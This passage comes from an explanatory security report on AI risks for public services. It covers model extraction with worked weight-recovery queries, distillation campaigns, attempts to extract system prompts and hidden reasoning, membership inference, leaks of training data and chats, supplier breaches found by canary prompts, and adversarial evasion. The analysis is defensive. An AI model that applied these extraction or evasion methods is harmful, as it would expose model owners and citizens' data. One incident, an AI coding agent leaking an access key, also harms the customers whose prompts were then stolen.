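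| System prompt disclosure | The operator's instructions, but no part of the model | The operator, usually only slightly |

Model extraction includes both copying a model's behaviour and recovering its parameters. Distillation also works through queries, but the distiller only wants a new model to become good at something, such as writing code, so the two models need not agree on every input.

### Three questions to a logistic model

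The basic case of parameter recovery comes from Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. It concerns logistic regression, a common way to estimate a probability, such as the probability that a claim is fraudulent. The model adds up weighted facts, like the toy fraud model in the first section, and then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

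*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*))

Here *b* is the intercept, the total when both facts are zero. Anyone who sees *p* can undo the squeezing, because the logarithm of the odds is the original total:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

Suppose the weights are 1.2 and −0.5 and the intercept is −1. An attacker who knows none of these numbers sends three inputs.

| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Score returned | Log-odds |
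|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1.0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.550 | 0.2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.182 | −1.5 |

The first row gives the intercept, −1. Moving from the first row to the second changes only *x*₁ and raises the log-odds by 1.2, so *w*₁ is 1.2. Moving from the first row to the third lowers the log-odds by 0.5, so *w*₂ is −0.5, and the attacker now has the whole model.

A model with *d* features has *d* weights and an intercept, so *d* + 1 queries are enough, provided each one adds new information. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) would not work, because they never vary *x*₂. In experiments on models with two possible outcomes, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and never more than 113. The amount of training data made no difference. They also trained a larger model on Amazon's prediction service as a stand-in for a victim's, and extracted it with 1,485 queries in about two and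 a half minutes.

Rounding the scores gives limited protection. With two decimal places, the same three queries give weights of about 1.20 and −0.52. With one decimal place, the scores become 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the attacker can work out only that *w*₁ is between 0.42 and 1.30. More queries narrow this range, because the attacker can look for inputs at which the rounded score changes.

Returning only a label is a stronger measure. Suppose the service reports only whether *p* is at least 0.5. An attacker who can enter fractions sets *x*₂ to 0 and searches for the value of *x*₁ at which the label changes, halving the search range each time. Ten queries locate this value at 0.833 to within a thousandth. Ten more, with *x*₁ fixed at 1, show that the label changes back when *x*₂ reaches 0.4. These two points give the ratios between the three numbers, which are all a fraudster needs, but not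 their size, since a model with 2.4, −1 and −2 would return identical labels.

If both facts are answers to yes-or-no questions, the attacker cannot enter fractions but can try all four possible inputs. Those four queries are enough to copy the model's behaviour completely, without revealing any of its parameters. With 30 such questions there would be more than a billion possible inputs, and the attacker would have to generalise from a sample. Tramèr and colleagues matched several kinds of model on more than 99% of inputs using labels alone, but needed up to 100 times as many queries as with exact scores.

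### Partial recovery from commercial language models

Copying a model by solving equations for its parameters takes one to four queries per parameter, according to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing. A language model with ten billion parameters would therefore take at least ten billion queries, which makes this method impractical. But part of a language model can be much easier to recover than the whole.

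The last layer of a language model turns a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the list has 1,024 numbers, the scores can vary in only 1,024 independent ways, however many tokens there are. An attacker collects sets of scores until each new set is a linear combination of earlier ones. The number of independent sets is the length of the list. From the same scores, the attacker can also recover the layer itself, up to a change of coordinates.

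In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method to recover the entire last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They estimated that recovering the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000. These models are now old, and the attack did not recover their other layers. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) extends the analysis by only one layer. Distillation is far more useful to someone who wants a working rival model.

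### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil somebody else's model without permission, usually through fake accounts.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* described much larger campaigns.

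| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Reported in February | – |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reported in February | Hundreds |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reported in February | – |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in one of two pools |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | – |
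| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly one every 100 seconds from each account. Moonshot and DeepSeek quietly passed their own customers' requests to Claude, rather than writing the questions themselves, and saved the answers for training.

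The totals are less certain than they look. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier accused Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the table's, so the figures cannot be added. If both are right, Alibaba sent at least 122 million exchanges in the eight weeks after 5 June. Either the campaign grew very quickly, or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

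Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter and uses these cases to argue for export controls on chips. Fortune (2026) questioned where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. But other sources offer some support. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, which began in early July, to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the US government agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy.

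The agencies' advisory contains at least one mistake. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later in 2025. There is good evidence that large distillation campaigns took place, but the details are less certain.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut harvested data by 90% to 99%. If a 90% cut applied to Alibaba's exchanges, 15 million would remain, more than in MiniMax's entire campaign in the February report. Uren doubts that governments can close the grey market behind the fake accounts, because students, programmers and hobbyists also buy from it. The sellers keep logs of what their customers ask and can sell the logs to distillers too.

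### Stolen files and leaked prompts

Stealing a model's weights requires an intrusion or a dishonest insider. The operators in OpenAI's case did not break its encryption or compromise a database, so their campaign was extraction, however valuable the results. Someone who steals the weights file has an exact copy of the model and can test as many inputs as they like on their own computer. The owner's query limits do not restrict these tests, and its query logs do not record them. The owner can protect the weights like any other valuable file, by keeping few copies, limiting who can read them and recording who does.

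A public body that rents a model has no parameter file to lose. GDS, for example, does not hold Claude's parameters, so a thief would have to break into a system that does. DWP's letter-scanning tools use a model that Facebook's AI group released to the public, so stealing it would be pointless. The risk is greater for models that a department trained itself, such as a risk-scoring model, which may be small enough to attach to an email.

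System prompt disclosure takes the operator's instructions, not the model's file or behaviour. A user gets the model to repeat the instructions, but the model may invent plausible ones instead. An attacker would have to compare answers from several conversations to tell the difference.

Determined attackers can extract withheld text from models. Anthropic saw one company send more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to try to extract Claude's reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, and the company used the successful ones in a larger attack. Someone who wanted GOV.UK Chat's prompts could do the same on a smaller scale.

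The harm from a leaked prompt depends on what it contains. A rule such as "answer only from the guidance provided" would not embarrass anyone, although GDS believes its prompts would help people get round the safeguards. Leaking a password or the address of an internal system would be serious, and neither should be in the prompt. Rules about which records a citizen may see should not exist only in the prompt, because a rule that depends on secrecy fails once somebody reads it.

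### Is model theft a serious threat to public services?

Model extraction or theft is a serious threat if the service owns the model, keeping the model secret protects something, and attackers can query the model or access its file. Few services meet all three conditions.

An information chatbot like GOV.UK Chat usually runs on a rented LLM. If a rival distils Claude, Anthropic loses sales, but GDS's service is unaffected. The chatbot is also a poor way to distil Claude, because it answers only from government guidance. A casework agent would probably rent its model too, and an attacker would care more about the agent's access to records than about the model's parameters.

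Suppliers' defences can still harm departments. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. According to Anthropic, the signs of distillation include huge volumes of very similar prompts on a narrow subject. A benefits office using a model to sort its post would send prompts like these too. There is no report of a supplier mistaking a public body's use for distillation, but a department should ask what would happen if one did. Altered answers would be worse than a blocked account, because staff might not notice them.

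Another defence is to show a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, as Claude now does. This makes stolen transcripts less useful for training, but it also makes agents harder to audit, because a department has less to examine when it wants to know why an agent changed a record.

The risk-scoring model comes closest to meeting the conditions. The department often owns it, and a copy would let claimants rehearse their answers before submitting a form. But outsiders can rarely query it as extraction requires. Amazon's service returned exact scores for any input, including nonsense. A claimant never sees a score and may learn only that staff have asked for more evidence. Each query is also a claim made under somebody's name, and a false one could lead to prosecution.

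Suppose the model uses 30 facts. An attacker who could see exact scores would need 31 queries. If one who saw only labels needed 100 times as many, that would mean 3,100 claims. This is 0.2% of the 1.4 million advances DWP pays in a year, so the number alone might not attract attention. But the attacker would need thousands of identities, and a gang with that many would do better to find one type of claim that gets through and repeat it. An employee who can enter test cases and see the scores could extract the model in an afternoon.

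### The Rotterdam welfare-fraud model

The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a risk-scoring model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, later obtained a complete copy of the model through freedom of information requests. It made more than 100 requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city to hand over everything needed to run its model.

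The methodology published by Lighthouse Reports describes a model that uses 315 facts about a person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on appearance. It runs them through 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, and adds up the results to give a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everybody by score and investigated about 1,000 people a year from the top of the list, in some cases counting the toothbrushes in their homes.

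Citizens could hardly have extracted this model by querying it. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, which republished part of the investigation, auditors found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, so they did not even receive a label. The ranking also makes extraction harder, because whether a person reaches the top of the list depends partly on everyone else's score.

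With the file, the reporters could do everything a thief could. To test the effect of gender, they made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and compared the scores. They found that the model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people and people who spoke poor Dutch, among others. A fraudster could use the same method to find out which answers lower a score.

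Rotterdam had little to lose from the disclosure. Its own evaluation found the model only 50% better than picking people at random. If random checks found a breach of the rules in 10 cases out of 100 (an invented figure), the model's choices would find 15. If a leak had made the model useless, the city could have gone back to random checks and found five fewer breaches per 100 cases. The city had also stopped using the model in 2021, more than a year before it agreed to release the file.

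The release did cause one leak. For privacy reasons, the city refused to hand over the training data and sent charts instead, but the file containing the charts also held the real records, without names or postcodes.

### Secrecy and the duty to explain

The case for secrecy is that a fraud model stops working once fraudsters know how it works. Tramèr and colleagues consider confidentiality critical to the usefulness of such models, because someone who learns the model can often evade it. In the earlier profit formula, publishing the model would cut *f*, the cost of working out a method, to almost nothing.

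One reply is that claimants cannot change most of what the model uses. A 25-year-old who learns that people his age score highly cannot change his age, and the department should already be checking any facts he could lie about. This argument is convincing for a city whose officials already know the people they are scoring, but weaker for a service that takes new claims online, because a gang with stolen identities can pick the ones with the right age and address.

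The case for openness starts from the state's duty to explain its decisions. A legal scholar quoted in The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) argued that when the state takes away an entitlement, "at the very least, they should tell us why." Defenders of secrecy can accept this and still keep the model private, because an investigator can explain that a claimant lost a benefit because of undeclared income without revealing the model's weights.

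But that explains only the decision, not why someone was selected for investigation. A woman with nothing to hide may still want to know why investigators came to her home. Her own case could not show her that the model scored women higher, because that takes a comparison of many people. Officials might not make that comparison either. Rotterdam wrote code to test its model for bias but never ran it. Meanwhile, a Rotterdam alderman said on television that there was "no bias in both the input and output", according to the Pulitzer Center. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that France's social security agency never audited its model for bias.

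The best answer defenders of secrecy can give is to propose an independent auditor who sees everything and publishes only the findings. The Rotterdam case also supports this argument, since the city paused its model after an outside audit, two years before the journalists published. When the city paused it, the model had been choosing people to investigate for about four years, so the audit should have come before the launch.

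Explanations can reveal a model. If a department used a logistic model with 30 facts and told each claimant their exact score, 31 claimants whose facts differed enough could compare letters and work out every weight. Telling people which facts counted most, without numbers, reveals much less and is more useful to most of them.

A department can publish the facts its model uses, the model's accuracy and the results of its bias tests, while keeping the weights and threshold private as long as the model is in use. Auditors should see all of this information. Once the department retires the model, the case for secrecy is usually weak, and publishing the details can help others learn from its mistakes.

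It should first check that nobody else still uses the model. The Netherlands phased out a simpler fraud scorecard nationally in 2020, but Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that several municipalities had kept using software with exactly the same scoring. Lighthouse Reports has since put a working reconstruction of the scorecard online, where anyone can try out answers.

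## Leakage of citizens' data from models, logs and suppliers

Citizens' data can leak from a model or from the systems around it, and the defences against one kind of leak do little against the other. Rotterdam refused to hand over the records behind its risk-scoring model, but a file of charts exposed them without anyone having to extract them from the model.

| Route | What gets out |
|---|---|
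| **From the model** | |
| Membership inference | Whether a given person's record was in the training data |
| Model inversion | An estimate of what the training data looked like, such as a face |
| Extraction of memorised text | Passages of training data, word for word |
| **Around the model** | |
| Retrieval that ignores access rights | Records that the user has no permission to see |
| Stored conversations | Whatever people typed, and the replies |
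| Supplier breach | Prompts in transit or in a supplier's storage |
| Unapproved staff use | Records that staff paste into outside tools |

A hijacked assistant can also send data out, as in the EchoLeak case.

### Membership inference

Training reduces a model's error on the examples it sees, so the model is often a little more confident about those than about similar new ones. In membership inference, an attacker who already has someone's record uses this difference to work out whether the record was in the training data:

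1. The attacker trains several imitation models, some with the record and some without it.
2. The attacker notes how confident each group of models is about the record.
3. The attacker sends the record to the real model and checks which group its confidence resembles more.

The attack's true-positive rate is the share of members it correctly names, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly names. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 100,000 are in the training data, and an attack has a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It names 50 of the 1,000 members and 99 of the 99,000 non-members. About a third of the people it names (50 of 149) are members, compared with 1% of the city.

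In a population of 1,000 members and 99,000 non-members, an attack that is right 60% of the time about each group would name 600 members and 39,600 non-members, so only 1.5% of the people it named would be members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore argued for judging attacks by their true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. An attack that identifies a few people with confidence is a privacy problem even if it is useless for everyone else.

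Learning that someone is in a model's training data matters only if it reveals something about them. If a tax office trains a model on every taxpayer, membership reveals almost nothing. If a department trains a model only on benefit claimants, membership reveals that the person has claimed a benefit, which an employer or a former partner might want to know. Membership would be more damaging still if the model were trained only on proven fraud cases.

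The attacker also needs the person's record and a way to see the model's scores. A landlord might know enough about a tenant to fill in most of a claim form, but claimants and landlords never see a score. An insider or someone with a copy of the model file is a more likely attacker. This is another reason for a department to be careful about publishing a model's weights, because anyone who has them can run this test on any record they hold.

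### What language models give away

Membership inference has worked poorly on large language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that attacks barely beat random guessing in most settings. These models are trained on a huge amount of text, most of it only once or a few times, so a single document has little effect on them. Membership is also hard to define when so much text on the web is nearly identical.

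Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried a much stronger attack in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, training many imitation models with up to a billion parameters each. The attack worked, but in realistic settings it ranked a random member above a random non-member less than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Few attackers would pay for that much training to gain such a small advantage over guessing.

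Memorised text is a more practical concern because the attacker doesn't need to have the record already. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT abandon its usual style and produce raw training text. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200, and some contained real people's contact details. That model is now old, but the result showed that training a model to behave like an assistant can hide memorised text without removing it.

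Models most readily memorise text that is repeated in their training data. If a department fine-tunes a model on its post, the data may contain duplicates it did not expect, for example when a claimant sends the same letter six times to get an answer. Removing duplicates before training takes little effort and reduces memorisation. GDS avoids the problem with GOV.UK Chat by not training any model on users' questions.

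Model inversion works backwards from a model's outputs to an input that would produce them. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) reconstructed recognisable faces from a facial recognition model, given only a person's name and access to the model. The attack worked because each name was a separate category. A fraud model has only two categories, each covering thousands of people, so inversion would produce something like a typical fraudulent claim rather than a real person's claim.

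### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. Take two training sets, *D* and *D*′, that differ by one record. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible resulting models,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + *δ*

Here *ε* limits how much the two probabilities can differ, and *δ* is a tiny allowance for failure. Smaller values give more privacy. The usual method caps the influence of each example at every step of training and then adds random noise.

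The definition puts a ceiling on every membership inference attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet:

true-positive rate ≤ e^*ε* × false-positive rate + *δ*

With *ε* = 2 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, no attack can catch more than about 0.74% of members. In the city of 100,000, an attack at that limit would name 106 people, of whom 7 would be members, so the attack that caught 50 would be impossible. With *ε* = 8 and the same false-alarm rate, the formula gives a ceiling of 298%, which guarantees nothing because it is above 100%. A buyer therefore learns very little from a supplier's claim of differential privacy if the supplier does not state *ε*.

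The noise added for differential privacy makes a model less accurate. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with *ε* of at most 2. By Google's own comparison, it was about as capable as models from five years earlier that were trained without differential privacy. Its guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person, so someone who appears in hundreds of documents gets less protection.

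A risk-scoring model is much smaller, and a department with a million past claims could probably add the noise with little loss of overall accuracy. But Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that accuracy fell most for groups with few examples. A benefits office would have to check that protecting everyone's privacy this way did not lead to more wrong flags for a small minority.

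### Retrieval that ignores access rights

Differential privacy cannot protect records that a system looks up, because it looks them up to show them to somebody. Whether this is a leak depends on who is asking. A security tester's account published by the Cloud Security Alliance describes an organisation's chatbot that offered to query employee data. When the tester asked how many departments there were, the chatbot queried a database and answered 73. It then ran a query that the tester had written and returned the rows.

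Like the Slack assistants described earlier, the chatbot used its own access to the data instead of the user's. A letter-reading assistant with one search index for a whole department could have the same fault and show housing staff the medical letters in a disability claim. The remedy is to apply the user's permissions in ordinary software before the search, so that records the user may not see never reach the prompt.

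### Stored conversations

The largest known exposures involve saved chats. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that in January 2026 a security researcher called Harry could read 300 million messages, including questions about suicide, from more than 25 million users of the app Chat & Ask AI. The app stored its data on Google's Firebase platform, with settings that let almost anyone count as a logged-in user. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* adds that the developer fixed the error within hours of hearing about it, and that Harry found the same flaw in 103 of 200 other iPhone apps.

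In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found an open storage area belonging to 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) put the total at 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, gives a slightly higher total. Most of the files were not chat logs, so the number of those logs is a better measure of the harm to privacy. Nobody has confirmed that a criminal copied any of the files.

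People also publish chats without realising it, because many chatbots let users create a link to a conversation and search engines may find the page. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats, some with medical and psychological questions. 404 Media's *Tons of Peoples’ Claude Chats and Creations are Exposed on Google* describes the same problem with Claude. Shared links can also be found without a search engine. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Under Fire After Researchers Uncover 6,800 Share Links* (2026), researchers found links to Muse chats in public records of the internet's address system, and Meta paused the feature. A public service can avoid these leaks by not offering share links.

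### The Dragos test of AI suppliers

A department that rents a model sends citizens' words to a supplier, and usually has to rely on the supplier's assurances about what happens to them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos checked this by sending about two million prompts to AI services, each with its own planted secrets, known as canary tokens. Some were web links, and others were working login keys for empty Amazon cloud accounts. Each secret existed in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have got it from that prompt.

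The test ran from July to November 2026 and exposed break-ins at three companies that host models. None of them knew until Dragos told them. In the largest, an attacker stole every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including some that the host had rejected before a model ran. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) notes that copying requests on arrival would defeat any setting applied later, although Dragos inferred from the pattern that the copying happened there and has not confirmed it. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

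Some of the stolen requests carried a "Zero Data Retention" flag, which is supposed to mean that the supplier never stores the prompt. The flag is a promise about the supplier's own conduct, so it does not stop an intruder from taking prompts.

Other suppliers apparently broke the promise themselves. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that an unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no collection or retention. Software could have opened the links without anyone reading the prompts, but one link appeared in a workplace chat 24 days later, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Prompts sent to American hosts of the lab's models triggered the same system, so choosing a host by country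 did not control where the data went.

Data also leaked through cheap resellers. Some sellers on an online marketplace offered access to models at the lowest price, recorded the requests and tried the passwords they found in them. One of these sellers, on a home connection in France, typed the login attempts by hand.

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosts, describes its response in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It dropped three hosts and withdrew the no-retention label from 125 of the connections it offers, some only as a precaution. It said that nobody had broken into its own systems. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the three dropped hosts are the three that Dragos found.

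Three hosts have published accounts of their own incidents, which Cornelißen (2026) summarises in *Dragos*. At Together AI, an AI coding agent put an access key in a public code repository, and somebody used it to download stored samples of customers' prompts. At Phala, an attacker took over a server that lacked the company's full protections. At Novita, a routing error sent some requests to another company.

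The two million prompts were the bait, and Dragos's findings do not give a rate of theft per prompt or per supplier. The method detects only thieves who use what they steal. Someone collecting medical letters would have no reason to try a login key, so an unused canary is weak evidence of safety. A benefits office could use better bait, such as a fictional claimant with an email address that appears nowhere else. Any message to that address would mean somebody had read the file.

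The results are most worrying for a department that buys through a chain of resellers. GDS runs Claude in an Amazon account it controls, so it has to trust fewer companies, though it still has to trust Amazon.

### Staff who use unapproved tools

An official who pastes a claimant's letter into a personal chatbot account sends it to a supplier that has no contract with the department. In *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) call this "Shadow AI". They report that the UK Cabinet Office warned civil servants in 2023 not to put sensitive data into generative AI tools, after many had already started using them. An employee can adopt a tool in minutes, while a new policy takes months or years. None of the five governance frameworks they examined covers the problem in enough detail for a public body to act on.

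There is little evidence of how often government staff share confidential data with AI tools. Salahuddin and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the security company UpGuard in which more than 80% of workers used unapproved AI tools and 38% had shared confidential work data with an AI platform. The survey covered workers in general. Civil servants may share less because they are more careful, or more because their approved tools are worse. Most public bodies cannot see this traffic, so they could not produce a better estimate.

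In October 2025 the New South Wales government announced that a former contractor had uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT that March. The spreadsheet contained personal details of up to 3,000 people who had applied to a housing programme for flood victims. The upload required no technical skill, and the people affected learned of it about seven months later.

### Government assistants and their critics

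One way to discourage staff from using unapproved tools is to give them an approved one. In February 2026, Massachusetts announced an assistant for its state workforce (Commonwealth of Massachusetts, *Governor Healey Announces Massachusetts to Become First State to Deploy ChatGPT*, 2026). *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool* (Smith, 2026) reports that by October, after a run of AI hacking incidents, officials were still assuring the public that residents' data was safe with the assistant, while advocates had concerns and lawmakers were considering new privacy and AI bills.

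Staff with a good official tool have less reason to use a personal account, and the state can negotiate terms with one supplier. But the official tool also gathers many agencies' conversations in one place, and residents whose letters end up in it have not been asked for their consent. An assurance that data is "safe" is hard to assess unless it covers who can read the conversations, how long they are kept and which other companies receive them.

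The protections on GOV.UK Chat are more specific but still have gaps. Its pattern filter will catch a card number but not "my daughter Ellie has epilepsy and we live above the chip shop", which identifies a child to people in the town. Attackers could also steal conversations from the copy in Google's analytics service.

### Which route exposes the most data

| Route | Largest case described above | Who is known to have obtained data |
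|---|---|---|
| Stored conversations | 300 million messages, over 25 million users | A researcher, who took a sample |
| Shared links | Over 370,000 chats | Search engines |
| Supplier breach | Three hosts, number of people unknown | Attackers, who used the planted keys |
| Unapproved staff use | Up to 3,000 people | The supplier of the tool |
| Memorised text | Over 10,000 passages | Researchers |
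| Membership inference | Laboratory tests only | Researchers |

Stored conversations account for the large majority of the documented exposure, usually because someone misconfigured the storage. The table's rows use different units, but attacks on models would not rank first under any sensible conversion.

The margin is probably exaggerated, because researchers can find open storage by scanning for it but needed two million baited prompts to find three break-ins at suppliers. The biggest cases also come from consumer apps, whose developers may be more careless than a government department. Supplier breaches could therefore be the larger danger for public services, particularly because the Dragos thieves were real attackers.

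For most departments, the amount of text they keep matters more than the privacy of the model's parameters. If GOV.UK Chat received a million questions a year, a thief who copied the stored questions once would get about a million under the present 12-month rule, or about 82,000 if GDS deleted them after 30 days. To preserve evidence for disputes, GDS could keep the answers for the full year and delete only the users' words after a month, though an answer often repeats part of the question.

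## Evasion: inputs made to mislead a classifier

Evasion means shaping an input so that a model misjudges it, without changing the model. For example, a claimant might doctor a payslip to get a lower risk score. The false figure can affect only that claim's score, whereas poisoning would change the model, which might then misjudge other people's claims too. A prompt injection would give the model an instruction rather than a false figure.

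The risk-scoring model is the most obvious target in the four example services. Many services rely on classifiers that check faces and identity documents when people sign up online, and impostors try to evade those too.

### Adversarial examples

Researchers mostly study evasion through adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to change a model's output. If *f* is the model, *x* the original input and *t* the output the attacker wants, the attacker looks for the change *δ* that solves

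minimise ‖*δ*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*

Here ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change, for example the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In a photograph, the smallest change that misleads the classifier may be invisible to a person.

Small changes to an input can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a simple model multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Turning one pixel from black to white changes the score by only 0.01. Few people would notice if every pixel changed by 0.02, but making the pixels with positive weights that much brighter and those with negative weights that much darker raises the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.

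Claim forms are hard to manipulate because they might have only 30 fields, and some values, such as the number of children, must be whole numbers. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar obstacle in network security, where methods designed for images produced inputs that could not occur in practice. Facial recognition is easier to attack because the model receives faces as images. In one experiment, researchers printed a pair of glasses frames that made a facial recognition system identify the wearer as someone else.

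To solve the formula exactly, an attacker needs the model or a good copy of it. Without either, the attacker has to estimate the answer by sending queries.

### Trying until something passes

Fraudsters need only a change that passes, not the smallest one, and they can usually find it by trial and error. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for US state unemployment agencies, according to Vassilev and colleagues. People wore masks, used deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) or showed pictures of someone else. In a later case, prosecutors said that a man in New Jersey had used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

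A Spanish case from August 2026 involved a similar approach with better equipment. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that a man allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people and obtain digital certificates, which can be used to sign documents legally. He is accused of using face-changing software during live video checks, along with forged documents and a lighting rig that imitated their security features. The software failed briefly and showed his real face. Police arrested him in Murcia, according to Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* (2026).

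### When a change is worth making

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, gave a theory of how people respond to a classifier they know something about. They describe a game between a Jury, which chooses the classifier, and a Contestant, who can change features at a cost before the Jury classifies them. If a favourable decision is worth *G*, and *f* is 1 for a favourable decision and 0 otherwise, a person with features *x* gains by changing them to *y* when

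*G* × (*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)) > *c*(*x*, *y*)

where *c* is the cost of the change.

Suppose a council offers a one-off hardship grant of £400 to people who have less than £2,200 coming in that month. Its model scores each claimant by adding their declared wages to the largest other payment into their bank account. The council pays the grant only if this score is below 2,200. Tom earns £800 in wages and is due £1,500 for a building job, so his score would be 2,300. He could lower it in three ways, and the costs given for them are invented for this example.

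| Change | New score | Cost to Tom | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare wages of £690 | 2,190 | £220 | £180 |
| Get the customer to pay in two halves | 1,550 | £10 | £390 |
| Work fewer hours and earn £690 | 2,190 | £110 | £290 |

Lying costs him the expected penalty, set here at £2 for every £1 of wages he hides, while working less costs him the lost pay. All three changes are worth making by the formula, and splitting the payment is the best.

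Lying about his wages is an attack. He still has £2,300 coming in, and he intends the model to misjudge him.

Working fewer hours is not an attack, because Tom now has £2,190 coming in and is entitled to the grant. The model's new answer is correct. The council may dislike rewarding people for working less, but that is a problem with its rules. Hardt and colleagues judge a classifier by the person's original features, so this payment would be a mistake under their theory. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) distinguishes changes that alter the correct answer from those that don't.

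It is harder to say whether splitting the payment is an attack, because everything Tom tells the council is true. If he asked for two halves to get under the limit, he was trying to mislead the model, which makes it an attack, but it isn't one if the customer always pays half in advance. The bank statement looks the same in both cases, and the council would struggle to prove what Tom intended. It would do better to change the model to count all the payments, so that his score would be 2,300 however the customer paid.

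People can also evade a model for a good reason. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities* gives the example of activists who change words in their posts to get past automated moderation. A claimant whom a model keeps misclassifying might similarly reword a form, and a council that treated this as fraud would be punishing the claimant for the model's error.

### The price of keeping liars out

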